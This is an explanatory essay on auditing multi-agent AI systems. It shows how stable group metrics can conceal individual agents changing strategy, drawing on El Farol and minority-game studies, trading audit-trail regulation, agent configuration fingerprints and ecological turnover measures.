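# Stable group metrics and changing individual strategies in the evaluation of multi-agent AI systems

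## How a steady total can conceal changing agents

A multi-agent system is a group of computer programs that act in a shared setting, where the result of one program's choice depends on what the others choose. Trading programs on an exchange are an old example. Programs built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are a newer one. Ilami and Heydari (2026) observe in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* that these programs increasingly negotiate, allocate resources and compete on behalf of people and organisations.

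Each program in the group is an agent, meaning that it chooses its own actions and an observer can follow it over time. Its strategy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on its situation and history. For example, buying a share on Tuesday is an action, while "buy whenever the price has fallen two days running" is a strategy that also applies to future days.

A group metric is one number that describes the whole population, such as average reward, market price or total attendance. Ilami and Heydari, for instance, had ten copies of one language model play six games. In most of the games, they scored the group by adding up what all ten copies earned over 20 rounds, with slightly less weight on later rounds. The operator of a system often cares about a number like this, but nobody can work out from the sum what each copy earned, let alone what strategy it used.

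### Three levels of description

A population of agents can be described in three ways. The outcome is the group metric. The strategy mix is the share of the population that holds each strategy at a given time. The assignment records which agent holds which strategy. The assignment determines the mix, and the mix, together with the agents' circumstances, determines the outcome (or its average, where the strategies involve chance). But different assignments can produce the same mix, and different mixes can produce the same outcome.

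A group outcome can stay constant while the mix of strategies changes. Suppose strategies A and B both earn five points a round. If the share of agents using A drifts from 60 per cent to 10 per cent, average reward stays at five throughout. The mix can also stay constant while individual agents change strategies, if equal numbers switch in each direction. "Turnover" can refer to either kind of change, so auditors have to specify which they mean.

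### Sixty and forty

In a group of 100 agents, 60 hold strategy A and 40 hold strategy B. A week later, the same agents are again split 60 to 40. These totals don't show how many agents switched strategies during the week.

The count stays the same only if each agent that switches from A to B is matched by one that switches from B to A. Only 40 agents started with B, so there can be at most 40 such pairs. The number of switchers is therefore an even number from 0 to 80, and the two counts are no evidence for one number in that range over another. Shuffling the strategies among the agents at random would give about 48 of them a different strategy, and the count would be the same as if none had switched.

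More counts of the same kind do not show whether agents are switching. If every weekly count for a year is 60 and 40, there may have been no switches at all, or 80 agents may have switched every week.

The counts do limit how many agents can have switched strategies. With two strategies and an unchanged split, the number of switchers is at most twice the size of the smaller group. Among 100 agents, a repeated split of 95 and 5 therefore allows at most ten. If the split moves from 60–40 to 65–35, between 5 and 75 agents have switched. These limits are narrow only when nearly all agents hold the same strategy, and auditors seldom worry about that case.

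If evaluators record which strategy each agent holds on two dates, they can count exactly how many agents hold a different strategy on the second date. They will still miss an agent that switches to strategy B and back between those dates, so the number of switches they count depends on how often they record strategies.

### The El Farol bar problem

The best-known model of an average that stays steady while individuals keep changing their behavior concerns a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that had Irish music on Thursdays. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, the economist Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who decide each week whether to go. The evening is pleasant if fewer than 60 turn up. The people cannot consult one another and know only the attendance in past weeks. Each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 people and stays at home if they expect more.

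A forecast shared by all 100 people would prove wrong, because everyone would go to the bar if it predicted low attendance and nobody would go if it predicted high attendance. Arthur therefore gave each simulated person their own random set of 6, 12 or 23 forecasting rules, drawn from a pool of several dozen types. Suppose attendance over the last five weeks was 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. Agents relying on "same as last week" forecast 35 and those relying on "same as two weeks ago" forecast 22, so both groups go. Agents relying on "same as five weeks ago" forecast 76 and those relying on "last week's figure mirrored around 50" forecast 65, so they stay at home.

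In each simulated week, every agent acts on the forecast of whichever of its rules has been most accurate so far. The resulting attendance then becomes public, and every agent uses it to rescore all its rules, including those it did not act on. An agent's set of rules never changes, but rescoring can change which rule ranks highest and therefore which one the agent acts on next. Here, an agent's strategy for the week means the rule it acts on that week.

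Attendance in these experiments varied from week to week, but its average always converged to 60. On average, 40 per cent of the rules in use forecast attendance above 60 and 60 per cent forecast attendance below it, a split that sends 60 people to the bar. The rules in each group kept changing. Arthur compared the result to "a forest whose contours do not change, but whose individual trees do".

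Arthur explained the steady average attendance by feedback. Suppose that for some time 70 per cent of the active rules forecast more than 60. Only about 30 people would then come. Rules that forecast about 30 would become more accurate, more agents would act on them, and attendance would recover. Arthur acknowledged that this argument looked hard to make mathematically exact, and that it fails if the rules do not cover the range of possible attendance. If every rule forecast below 60, all 100 people would come every week. The paper charts attendance over 100 weeks but does not count how many agents changed their active rule from one week to the next, so it supports the statement that turnover continued but gives no rate.

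### The physicists' objection

In *Shedding light on El Farol*, the physicists Challet, Marsili and Ottino call the convergence of average attendance trivial because agents with no intelligence can achieve it. They consider agents that draw their rules at random from every possible way of turning past attendances into a forecast between 0 and 100. Whatever the history, the forecast of such a rule is equally likely to be any of those 101 numbers, 60 of which are below 60. An agent goes when its forecast is below 60, so it will go about 59 per cent of the time. A hundred such agents will therefore produce an average attendance of about 59 without learning anything.

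The original experiments used a few dozen hand-made rules, many of them sensible, rather than that complete set, so the argument does not strictly prove that the average of 60 was built in from the start. Challet and colleagues think the same is probably true of any reasonable collection of rules that is not biased towards high or low forecasts, and this seems broadly right. At the least, an average near capacity is not evidence that the agents have adapted.

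In their view, what matters is how far attendance swings around 60, because every empty seat and every person over capacity is a waste. As a benchmark, if 100 people each went with a probability of 60 per cent, independently, the standard deviation of attendance would be just under 5, and most weeks would fall between 50 and 70. In simulations by Challet and colleagues, adaptive agents who looked back only two weeks coordinated less well than agents choosing at random, precisely in the region where average attendance matched capacity.

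Fogel, Chellapilla and Angeline (1999), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality Reconsidered*, got even larger swings by letting agents invent rules. Every week, each agent made slightly altered copies of its ten forecasting formulas, kept the ten most accurate, and repeated this ten times before deciding whether to attend. Over 300 runs of 982 weeks, average attendance settled at 56.3, and in a typical run the standard deviation was 17.6. They concluded that the mean did not usefully describe such a run.

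Averaging across runs can also make attendance look steadier than it was. When Fogel and colleagues averaged attendance across all 300 runs, the standard deviation of the resulting line was only about 1, roughly what you would get by averaging 300 unrelated series that each had a standard deviation of 17.6. The averaged line is nearly flat, but no single run looked like it. Readers need to know what each point on a chart represents before they try to explain why the line is flat.

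Attendance does not have to settle at 60. *The Impact of Meta-Strategy on Attendance Dynamics in the El Farol Bar* (Cohen and Restrepo, 2023) varied how agents choose among their rules. When agents had few rules and short memories, and favoured whichever rule had most often led to the right decision, attendance could settle at a constant level above the threshold, so the bar was too full every week. When agents had many rules and favoured the one with the smallest forecasting errors, they all converged on nearly the same rule, and attendance could alternate between nobody and everybody. These findings fit a condition Arthur gives in a later summary, *The El Farol Bar Problem*, that the pattern holds as long as the forecasts are reasonably diverse.

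The bar problem is therefore weak evidence that adaptive agents will bring a total to its best level. The point about the forest still holds, because the agents' rules can keep changing indefinitely even when average attendance is near 60. And if agents choosing at random can also produce an average near 60, the average is less informative about the agents than the original paper suggested.

### The same line from other populations

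A population in which almost nobody changes can produce the same average. *Three Essays on Bounded Rationality and Individual Learning in Repeated Games* (Whitehead, 2008) keeps the bar but replaces the forecasting rules with reinforcement learning, in which an agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever has paid off. People who go often tend to find the bar pleasant and so go more, while people who seldom go tend to pick a crowded night and so stay away. Whitehead proved that such a population eventually sorts itself into those who always go and those who almost never do. Attendance still hovers around capacity. A chart of average attendance would not distinguish this population from the one in the forest comparison, which never stops changing.

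The minority game, a simplified version of the bar problem, includes cases between those extremes. An odd number of players repeatedly choose one of two sides, and the smaller side wins. Each player has a few fixed rules and follows whichever has the best record. The review *Minority Games* (2008) distinguishes "frozen" players, who always use the same rule, from "fickle" ones, who keep switching even after the game as a whole has reached a stationary state. Kets (2007), in *The Minority Game*, reports that no player is frozen when there are many players with short memories. As memory lengthens, the frozen share rises until it is large, then falls again when memories are very long. The average split is even in all these cases because the two sides are interchangeable.

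The size of the swings gives some indirect information about the players' memories, since swings are very large when memories are short and smallest at intermediate lengths, but interpreting it depends on knowing the kind of rule the players use. Experiments with human players have the same difficulty. Totals in games of this type are often close to what theory predicts, but Kets notes that such regularities "generally conceal non-equilibrium behavior at the individual level".

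In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 language-model agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, on a grid with a bar in the middle that became uncomfortable once 12 were inside. In all ten runs the number inside tended to settle slightly above 12, though in the run they describe most closely, agents kept walking in and out. This movement does not by itself establish that any agent changed its strategy, because an agent with one unchanging strategy, such as "leave when it is crowded and come back later", would walk in and out just as much.

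A total can also miss agents whose outcomes never change. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran groups of three or four language-model agents that repeatedly decided whether to request a unit of a limited resource. Three of the 154 agents went 100 rounds without obtaining it once. An alarm that goes off when total demand exceeds capacity would not have alerted an operator to these agents.

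An auditor of such a population will often see the chart of the total before the agents' records, and may never see the records. A shared limit, feedback or averaging could each keep the total steady, and it takes separate tests to establish which one does and how much the agents are changing. Before running those tests, the auditor has to decide what a level line alone allows anyone to infer about the agents.

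## Defining a strategy and keeping a record of each agent

To count how many agents change strategy, an auditor first has to define what counts as the same strategy and the same agent. Depending on the definitions, the same events can count as constant turnover or none at all. In Arthur's bar simulation, agents kept changing which forecasting rule they acted on, but no agent ever changed its strategy if the auditor defines a strategy as the whole procedure of keeping a set of rules and acting on whichever has been most accurate.

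### What counts as the same strategy

A strategy is a rule for choosing actions, but observers usually see only the actions, which can change while the strategy stays the same. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player a higher score in that round, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. A player using the strategy "tit-for-tat" cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous action. If the other player alternates between cooperating and defecting, the tit-for-tat player acts differently every round from the third round on. Its switch rate, the fraction of consecutive observations in which its action differs from the one before, is close to 100 per cent, even though it follows the same strategy throughout.

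A player can also change its strategy without changing its actions. If it drops tit-for-tat for "always cooperate", its actions will stay the same as long as its partner cooperates. There are eight fixed rules that consist of a first move, a reply to cooperation and a reply to defection (2 × 2 × 2). A partner who always cooperates never triggers the reply to defection, so even a very long record leaves two rules that fit equally well. An auditor who can run tests can have the partner defect once and see how the player replies. If only the record is available, the auditor should list the rules that fit it and the situations in which they would lead to different actions.

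Two programs with different code have the same strategy if they would choose the same action in every situation, but nobody can check every situation. Two trading programs might place the same orders throughout a calm year and then act differently in a crash because only one sells automatically after a large loss. A study of average profit in calm markets can give both programs the same label, but a study of crashes needs to label them separately.

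### Broad and narrow labels

Suppose 100 agents each buy a share after its price has fallen by some percentage, and 30 of them raise that percentage from 2 to 6. An auditor who labels them all "buys after a fall" will record no changes of strategy, while one who includes the percentage in the label will record 30. Merging labels can lower this count, to zero if every strategy gets the same label, but can never raise it, because an agent that moves between two broad categories must also move between the narrower categories inside them.

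Very narrow labels have the opposite effect. An auditor who treats every version of a program's source code as a new strategy will count a corrected spelling mistake in a comment as a change. Narrow labels also cause measurement errors to be counted as changes in strategy. Suppose the auditor estimates each agent's percentage from its trades, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, and no agent changes anything between two dates. About 86 of the 100 agents will still get a different label the second time if each label covers a tenth of a percentage point, compared with about 23 if each label covers a full point.

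A sensible test is whether replacing one rule with the other could change an outcome the audit examines. Financial supervisors use a similar threshold. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, has published a briefing on algorithmic trading for national supervisors. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, firms must retest an algorithm after each "material change", meaning any modification that may alter its behaviour, risk profile or compliance. A move from 2 to 6 per cent would probably qualify, unlike a spelling correction in a comment.

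Small changes can fall below any such threshold. According to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, firms should manage the risk that a series of small changes adds up to a material change that nobody has tested. If an agent raises its buying threshold by a tenth of a percentage point each week, each weekly review will find little difference, but after a year the buying threshold will be 5.2 percentage points higher. Auditors should therefore compare each agent with its record from a fixed starting date as well as with its previous observation.

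Because the labels affect the count so much, auditors should choose them before seeing the results. Reporting turnover for both a broad and a narrow set of labels also shows readers how much the result depends on that choice.

### What counts as the same agent

Suppose a company has a program called "purchasing agent 3" and replaces the language model behind it without changing the name. An auditor who identifies agents by name will see one agent that may have changed its strategy, while an auditor who identifies them by model will see one agent leave and another arrive, with neither changing strategy. Both descriptions are accurate, but identifying agents by name is more useful for tracking how the company's purchasing has changed, and identifying them by model is more useful for tracking how a particular model behaves over time.

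The easiest solution is to record two identifiers, one for the position and one for whatever fills it, with the start and end dates of each pairing. The auditor can then calculate turnover either way. Copies of the same model also need separate identifiers, because each copy has its own history and a strategy can respond to history. It is also worth logging when an operator restarts an agent with an empty memory, because the agent may then act differently under the same rule.

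### What European order records contain

Stock exchanges already keep records of this kind, because regulators need to find out who is behind suspicious patterns of orders. In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017) lists what the operator of a trading venue must record about every order, including the member firm that submitted it and the client the firm was acting for. Separate fields identify the person or algorithm within the firm responsible for the investment decision and the person or algorithm responsible for executing it.

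The decision and execution fields can identify different people or programs. A trader at a bank might decide to buy 100,000 shares and have a program split the purchase into small orders. The decision field would then contain the trader's national identifier, and the execution field would contain the program's code. If several people or programs took part in the execution, the firm has to decide which was primarily responsible and enter only that one.

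Each order also keeps its own code from the moment the venue receives it until it leaves the order book, and the venue must record the time and sequence of every event. Investigators can then reconstruct both an algorithm's action and the situation it was in when it acted, which helps them identify its strategy.

The decision field covers only people and algorithms inside the member firm, and it stays blank if a client made the decision. If a client sends orders from six of its own trading programs through one broker, the records identify the client but don't distinguish between the programs.

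A companion regulation, 2017/590, sets the conditions for the code that identifies an algorithm. The UK regulator's handbook has the text under the heading *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*. Each "set of code or trading strategy" must have a unique identification code, whatever instruments or markets the algorithm trades in. The firm must use that code consistently for the same algorithm or version. The code must also be unique over time, so the firm cannot give a retired algorithm's code to a new one.

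The ban on reusing identifiers makes it much easier to follow algorithms over several years. But the phrase "set of code or trading strategy" still leaves open when a changed algorithm counts as a new one. A firm that identifies algorithms by their code might issue a new identifier after every rewrite, while a firm that identifies them by strategy might keep one identifier through many rewrites. If an auditor compared the turnover of algorithms at the two firms, some of the difference could come from how they assign identifiers.

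These rules still applied in 2026. ESMA had considered amending them, but it proposed no changes in its *Final Report On RTS 22 on transaction data reporting under Art. 26* (2025) and opted for a wider review of reporting instead. That review led to its *Final Report On the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026), which recommends that firms report each transaction once rather than separately under three sets of rules. Supervisors would stop giving priority to a short list of optional fields, such as option type and the short-selling indicator. The fields that identify algorithms are not on the list, and firms would still have to keep records for five years.

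The main dispute in Europe is about cost. Linklaters' *ESMA’s final report proposes annual net cost savings* puts the current cost of the three reporting regimes at roughly €1 billion to €4.2 billion a year, and the expected saving at €250 million to €1 billion. The new system could start in the second half of 2031 at the earliest. There is also a privacy concern. Letting one firm report for both sides of a trade would save money, but between two financial firms it could mean handing over clients' personal data. Market participants objected, and ESMA concluded that firms' duty to supply personal information should stay as it is.

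### The Consolidated Audit Trail in the United States

The closest American equivalent is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders in US shares and options. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, adopted the rule requiring it in 2012, and the exchanges reported that it was fully in operation in July 2024. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), exchanges and brokers report when a customer's order originates, where they route it, and whether anyone modifies, cancels or executes it. The CAT's operator then links these reports into one history per order.

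A customer identifier lets regulators follow the same customer across brokers and exchanges. The older system, which regulators still use for some purposes, covers only completed trades, so it is a poor source for studying strategies that depend on cancelled orders. One such strategy is "spoofing", in which a trader places orders to mislead others, without intending to complete them.

Privacy objections have changed what the CAT contains. The original plan required exchanges to collect social security numbers, dates of birth, names and addresses. The SEC waived the requirement for social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers in 2020, and for the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals in 2025. In January 2026 it made these exemptions permanent and allowed exchanges to delete information they already held. Regulators can still use the customer identifier to follow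 a customer's trading, but they have to ask brokers who the customer is.

The cost has been even more contentious. In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the exchanges' initial budget for 2025 was over $248 million. One reason is that the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024, while the plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year. Cuts brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million. A federal appeals court struck down one funding arrangement in 2025, and market participants challenged its successor in March 2026. In *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, the industry group SIFMA blames flawed governance for "significant cost overruns" and wants the SEC to pay for the system out of its budget from Congress.

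In November 2026, as Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports, the SEC proposed taking over the CAT from 29 exchanges and associations. Congress would fund it, and firms would go on reporting substantially the same data. Newsroom America notes that the proposal would also rescind the 2012 rule. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, so the exchanges still run the system for now.

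The proposal also requires firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time. This matters for identifying strategies because many trading programs react to one another. If two firms' clocks differ by more than the time a program takes to react, an investigator who relies on their timestamps cannot tell which program moved first, and might mistake a program that follows others for one that leads.

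The identifiers the SEC describes are for orders, customers and large traders. An auditor could use them to see that a customer's trading had changed, but if that customer runs several algorithms, the auditor would need other information to work out which one was responsible. In Europe an auditor can often follow a single algorithm if it belongs to a member of the exchange.

### Groups of investors in Nokia shares

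Researchers can also use trading records to identify investors who behave alike, without seeing their code or asking about their plans. *Identification of clusters of investors from their real trading activity* (2011) does this for trading in Nokia shares from 1998 to 2003. The researchers classified each investor's trading on a given day as "buy", "sell" or "buy-sell". They linked investors whose actions coincided more often than chance could plausibly explain, then looked for clusters in the resulting network.

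For example, suppose two investors each bought on 50 of 250 trading days. If their timing were unrelated, they would buy on the same day about 10 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. If they bought on the same day 25 times, they would be linked. If the comparison ignored how often each investor trades, the most active investors would appear similar to almost everyone.

*Clusters of investors around Initial Public Offering* (2019), a study of newly listed companies, also linked individual investors whose trades coincided more often than chance would explain. It found that similar clusters formed repeatedly over several years and across different shares. Most of the clusters also appeared in the trading of a long-established share.

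This is good evidence that groups of investors who trade alike can persist or form again over several years, but weaker evidence that individual investors kept the same strategy, because a cluster can survive while its members come and go. An auditor would need to measure how long members stay as well as how long the cluster lasts. Investors who buy on the same days may also be reading the same news, and the researchers suggest that investors in the recurring clusters may share sources of information. If so, investors in one cluster could be using several different rules to respond to the same source.

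### Retrained algorithms and configuration fingerprints

An identifier shows which algorithm placed an order, but not whether the firm has retrained it since its previous order. A firm could retrain a trading model every night and keep the same identifier for years. EU firms must record material changes to their trading software, including who made and approved each change. The firm keeps that log and the trading venue keeps the order records, so an auditor needs both to find out whether an algorithm's behaviour changed after retraining.

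Some developers of tools for AI agents propose calculating an identifier from an agent's settings. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes open-source software that does this for 18 settings, including the agent's written instructions, tools, model name and level of access. The software converts the settings into a short code called a hash, which changes if even one character in them changes. If someone gives an agent a new tool after a company has approved the agent, the software detects the mismatch, lists what changed and requests a review.

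This is an improvement on a name that somebody has to remember to update, but the fingerprint covers only the listed settings. Quadri explicitly excludes changes in how the provider's model behaves, in the environment the agent's tools work in, and in the collection of documents the agent searches. A provider could update a model without changing its name, and the agent's fingerprint would stay the same even if the agent now made different decisions. Conversely, an extra comma in the instructions would change the fingerprint but might not affect behaviour.

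Comparing fingerprints therefore doesn't establish whether an agent's strategy has changed. One way to check is to give the agent the same test situations at regular intervals and compare its choices. This would give auditors some evidence of changes that the settings don't reflect.

Auditors also need to know who could have altered the record. The KYA software signs each entry with a secret key, and each signature depends on the previous entry, so anyone with the key can detect later tampering. But they could also forge a consistent record, and Quadri leaves protection against this to future work. If the company under audit holds the key, an outside auditor should collect copies of the record throughout the audit.

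### Panels and agents that leave

With reliable identifiers, an auditor can follow a panel, a set of identified agents observed repeatedly. Drawing a fresh anonymous sample each time takes fewer resources and can give a good estimate of the strategy mix on each date but, as with the group split 60 to 40, it doesn't show how many agents switched strategies. Larger samples make the totals more precise but still don't show this.

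An auditor can build a panel without knowing anyone's name, as long as each agent keeps the same code over time. The CAT's customer identifier still allows this after the removal of personal data. This could make panels easier to accept where operators or customers worry about privacy, although a detailed trading history may sometimes be enough to identify a customer.

The harder problem is that agents leave, often for reasons connected with their strategies. Suppose 30 of 100 agents change strategy between two dates. Many do badly, and their operators shut down 15 of the 30 before the second date. Of the 70 that kept their strategy, 5 also leave. Of the 80 agents still in the panel, 15 have changed strategy, or about 19 per cent, while the true figure is 30 per cent. The bias can also go the other way. If the agents that leave are mostly those that failed to adapt, change will look more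 common among the survivors than it was in the whole group.

The auditor can put limits on the error by calculating the total twice, first assuming that none of the missing agents changed strategy and then that all of them did. In this example, with 20 agents missing, the totals are 15 and 35 out of 100. A range of 15 to 35 per cent is less satisfying than a single figure, but it includes the correct answer, and 19 per cent is not close to that answer. To narrow the range, auditors can record each departing agent's last known strategy and its reason for leaving.

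New arrivals need a separate count because they have no earlier strategy to compare with. If 60 agents use strategy A and 40 use strategy B, and ten A agents leave and are replaced by ten B agents, the split becomes 50–50 without any agent changing its strategy. Some apparent departures are only changes of name. When a firm gives a retrained algorithm a new code, the new code often appears on the same day that the old one disappears, and under the same owner. Auditors should look for such pairs of codes before they calculate how many agents have left.

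## Measuring change in the mix of strategies

Once an auditor has labeled every strategy and recorded which agents hold it, they can compare the strategy mix on different dates. Ecologists have made the same kind of comparison for decades, with species in place of strategies and individual animals or plants in place of agents, and their measures can be used almost unchanged. Some of these measures track which species is which and others do not, so on the same data one kind can show a large change while the other shows none.

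### Measures that ignore identity

The simplest measure is richness, the number of strategies that at least one agent holds. It gives a strategy with one follower as much weight as a strategy with 5,000. Hill numbers, which take their name from the ecologist M. O. Hill, let the analyst choose how much weight to give to common strategies. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the strategies' shares of the population, the Hill number of order q is:

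N(q) = (p₁^q + p₂^q + …)^(1/(1 − q))

When q is 0, every strategy present adds 1 to the sum, so the result is richness. When q is 2, the result is the inverse Simpson index, 1/(p₁² + p₂² + …), which depends mainly on the most common strategies. The formula is undefined when q is 1, but as q approaches 1, the result approaches the exponential of the Shannon index, exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …). As q grows without limit, the result approaches 1 divided by the largest share, one form of the Berger–Parker index.

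Each of these measures gives an effective number of strategies, which is 10 when ten strategies are equally common. If one strategy has 91 per cent of the agents and nine others have 1 per cent each, richness is still 10, but the inverse Simpson index is about 1.2 because the population is close to having a single strategy. The formulas use only the list of shares, so swapping which strategy has which share doesn't change the result.

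### Measures that track identity

Jaccard dissimilarity compares the lists of strategies present on two dates. If *a* is the number of strategies present on both dates, *b* the number present only on the first and *c* the number present only on the second, the dissimilarity is (*b* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*). It ranges from 0, when the lists are identical, to 1, when they have no strategies in common. Some writers instead report Jaccard similarity, which is 1 minus the dissimilarity.

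Jaccard dissimilarity is easy to misread as the share of strategies that have disappeared. If 17 of a population's 100 strategies disappear and 17 new ones replace them, the combined list has 117 strategies, of which 34 appear on only one date. The dissimilarity is therefore 34/117, or 0.29, even though only 17 per cent of the original strategies have gone.

Bray–Curtis dissimilarity also accounts for how common each strategy is. It adds up the absolute differences in each strategy's count between the two dates and divides by the combined total count. With shares rather than counts, this is half the sum of the absolute differences. Mean rank shift ranks the strategies from most to least common on each date, then averages how many places the strategies present on both dates moved.

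Here is an example with four strategies:

| Strategy | Share on first date | Share on second date | Difference in share | Places moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 3 |
| B | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 1 |
| C | 20% | 30% | 10 points | 1 |
| D | 10% | 40% | 30 points | 3 |

The shares of the four strategies change from 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on the first date to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on the second. Richness stays at 4, and the inverse Simpson index stays at 1/(0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01), or 3.33. All other Hill numbers are also unchanged. Bray–Curtis dissimilarity is half of 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3, or 0.4. Mean rank shift is (3 + 1 + 1 + 3)/4, or 2, the highest value possible with four strategies. Jaccard dissimilarity is 0 despite the complete reversal of the order, because it depends only on which strategies are present, not on their shares.

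Mean rank shift has the opposite weakness. If 1,000 agents are split 253, 251, 249 and 247, and the order then reverses, mean rank shift is again 2, although a net movement of only eight agents could produce this change. Bray–Curtis dissimilarity would be 0.008. *Measuring change in biological communities* (Buckley, Day and colleagues, 2021) advises comparing results based on presence alone with results based on relative abundance, to see how much of a pattern comes from changes in abundance. An auditor can make that comparison with little extra work by reporting Jaccard and Bray–Curtis side by side.

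When the same agents are present on both dates, multiplying the Bray–Curtis value by the number of agents gives the smallest number that could have changed strategy. In a group of 100 agents, a value of 0.4 means that at least 40 changed.

### Agents that trade places

When the shares stay fixed, as in the 60–40 group, Bray–Curtis, Jaccard and mean rank shift are all 0. To count the exchanges, the auditor needs a panel and a switching table, which has a row for each strategy on the first date and a column for each strategy on the second. Here is one for 100 agents split 40, 30, 20 and 10 on both dates:

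| | A on second date | B on second date | C on second date | D on second date | Total on first date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A on first date** | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 40 |
| **B on first date** | 19 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| **C on first date** | 1 | 1 | 17 | 1 | 20 |
| **D on first date** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| **Total on second date** | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 100 |

The 56 agents on the diagonal, from top left to bottom right, kept their strategies. The other 44 switched, yet every measure of the mix stayed the same. Of those 44 switches, 37 were between A and B. Of the 30 agents that started with C or D, 26 kept their strategies.

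When switches are this concentrated between A and B, the auditor should recheck those two labels. Agents may be alternating between two quite different rules, or the labels may be too similar for the auditor's method to tell apart reliably. The table can't show which explanation is right. Merging the two labels would reduce the number of switches from 44 to 7.

A table for two dates also doesn't show whether the same agents keep switching. If 44 agents switch every week, they could be the same 44 each time, or all the agents could be taking turns. The auditor can find out by counting each agent's switches over many weeks. If agents join or leave, the table needs an extra row for arrivals and an extra column for departures.

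Ecological surveys seldom track individual animals, so they can measure changes in the mix of species but have no equivalent of the switching table. Their long records are still a good test of how the other measures behave in practice.

### Fish at Hinkley Point

Hinkley Point B was a nuclear power station on the Bristol Channel in south-west England. It drew in seawater for cooling, and filter screens caught the fish that came in with it. From January 1981, researchers collected fish from two of the screens for six hours each month, always at the same stage of the tide and from the same volume of water. *Temporal turnover and the maintenance of diversity in ecological assemblages* (Magurran and Henderson, 2010) analysed three decades of these samples, which contained more than 100,000 fish from more than 80 species.

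None of the six measures had a significant linear trend. The fitted line for richness stayed between about 38 and 40 species a year, and the line for the inverse Simpson index stayed near 4.4. Over the same period, the abundances of individual species changed substantially. Most pairs of species fluctuated almost independently, which is relevant to why the structure stayed steady.

Magurran and Henderson calculated two of the six measures, Bray–Curtis dissimilarity and mean rank shift, by comparing each year with the year before. The level lines for these two measures therefore mean that the mix of species kept changing at a roughly constant rate, not that it was stable. In a typical year, Bray–Curtis was about a third, and the average species moved about five places in the ranking.

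Magurran and Henderson then built a simulation to find out which patterns of change were compatible with the real data. In the model, each species fluctuates around its own long-term average. Its distance from that average in one year is α times its distance the year before, plus random noise. If α is 0.5 and a species is 100 fish above its average this year, the model predicts 50 above next year. If α is −0.5, it predicts 50 below. If α is 0, this year's figure does not affect next year's. All species have the same α and none affects another. They tried values of α from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.05, ran the model 1,000 times, and checked whether the average result for each measure fell within the 95 per cent confidence limits of the real data.

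The exponential of the Shannon index, the inverse Simpson index and the Berger–Parker index all matched the real data for any α between −0.8 and 0.8. Bray–Curtis and mean rank shift matched only when α was positive. For the core species, those present in most years, mean rank shift matched only when α was near 0.5. An analyst using only the diversity measures could not have told a population where a good year usually leads to a bad one from a population where success persists.

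The choice of range somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Magurran and Henderson regard strongly negative values as biologically unlikely because many of these fish live for several years, so it matters little that the diversity measures fail to exclude them. But the diversity measures also fail to exclude any positive value up to 0.8, while mean rank shift narrows the range considerably. The paper also suggests that measures of rank or composition may give earlier warning of a disturbance. This is plausible, but the simulation doesn't test it because the model contains no disturbance.

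### One hundred time series

One estuary might be unusual. In *Assemblage Time Series Reveal Biodiversity Change but Not Systematic Loss*, Dornelas and colleagues (2014) gathered 100 series of surveys from around the world, covering 35,613 species of mammals, birds, fish, invertebrates and plants. The number of species rose in 59 series and fell in 41, although the researchers had expected most places to be losing species. Most of the slopes were close to zero, and the overall trend was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The study is not entirely independent of the one at Hinkley Point, because Magurran was among the researchers and the 100 series include data that Henderson and others collected at a nuclear power station.

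To measure change in composition, they compared each sample with the first in its series. Jaccard similarity to that first sample fell in 79 of the 100 series, by an average of 0.01 a year, far faster than in their simulations of random arrivals and disappearances. Using a fixed starting point helps separate species that come and go from species that leave for good, which comparisons between consecutive years can't do. Similarity to the first sample soon stops falling if the same few species keep dropping out and returning, but it continues to fall if new species permanently replace old ones.

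A site loses fewer species than Dornelas and colleagues suggest when they describe the average decline in Jaccard similarity as a change in 10 per cent of the species per decade. If richness is constant, a fall in similarity from 1 to 0.9 means that about 5 of every 100 original species have been replaced, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 means that about 8 more have been replaced.

The finding about richness started a long argument. In a letter to the journal, *Overlooked local biodiversity loss*, Cardinale (2014) objected that most of the sample came from largely intact habitats and that it left out the main cause of local losses, the conversion of forests, wetlands and grasslands into farms and cities. Dornelas and colleagues replied that they had selected surveys only by their methods, and that the sample included heavily used places such as an oil terminal and commercial fishing grounds. They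 had found no survey of active tropical deforestation that met their criteria. They also complained that Cardinale had ignored the change in composition.

Gonzalez, Cardinale and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating local biodiversity change*, then measured how unrepresentative the 2014 study's sample was. They repeatedly drew random samples of locations from a world map of marine species richness and calculated how far each one differed from the whole map. The study's sites were 41 standard deviations from the average random sample, largely because the North Atlantic had 4.7 times its proper weight. They also argued that losses were clearest in the longest studies, and that surveys that began after a disturbance would record the recovery but miss the earlier damage.

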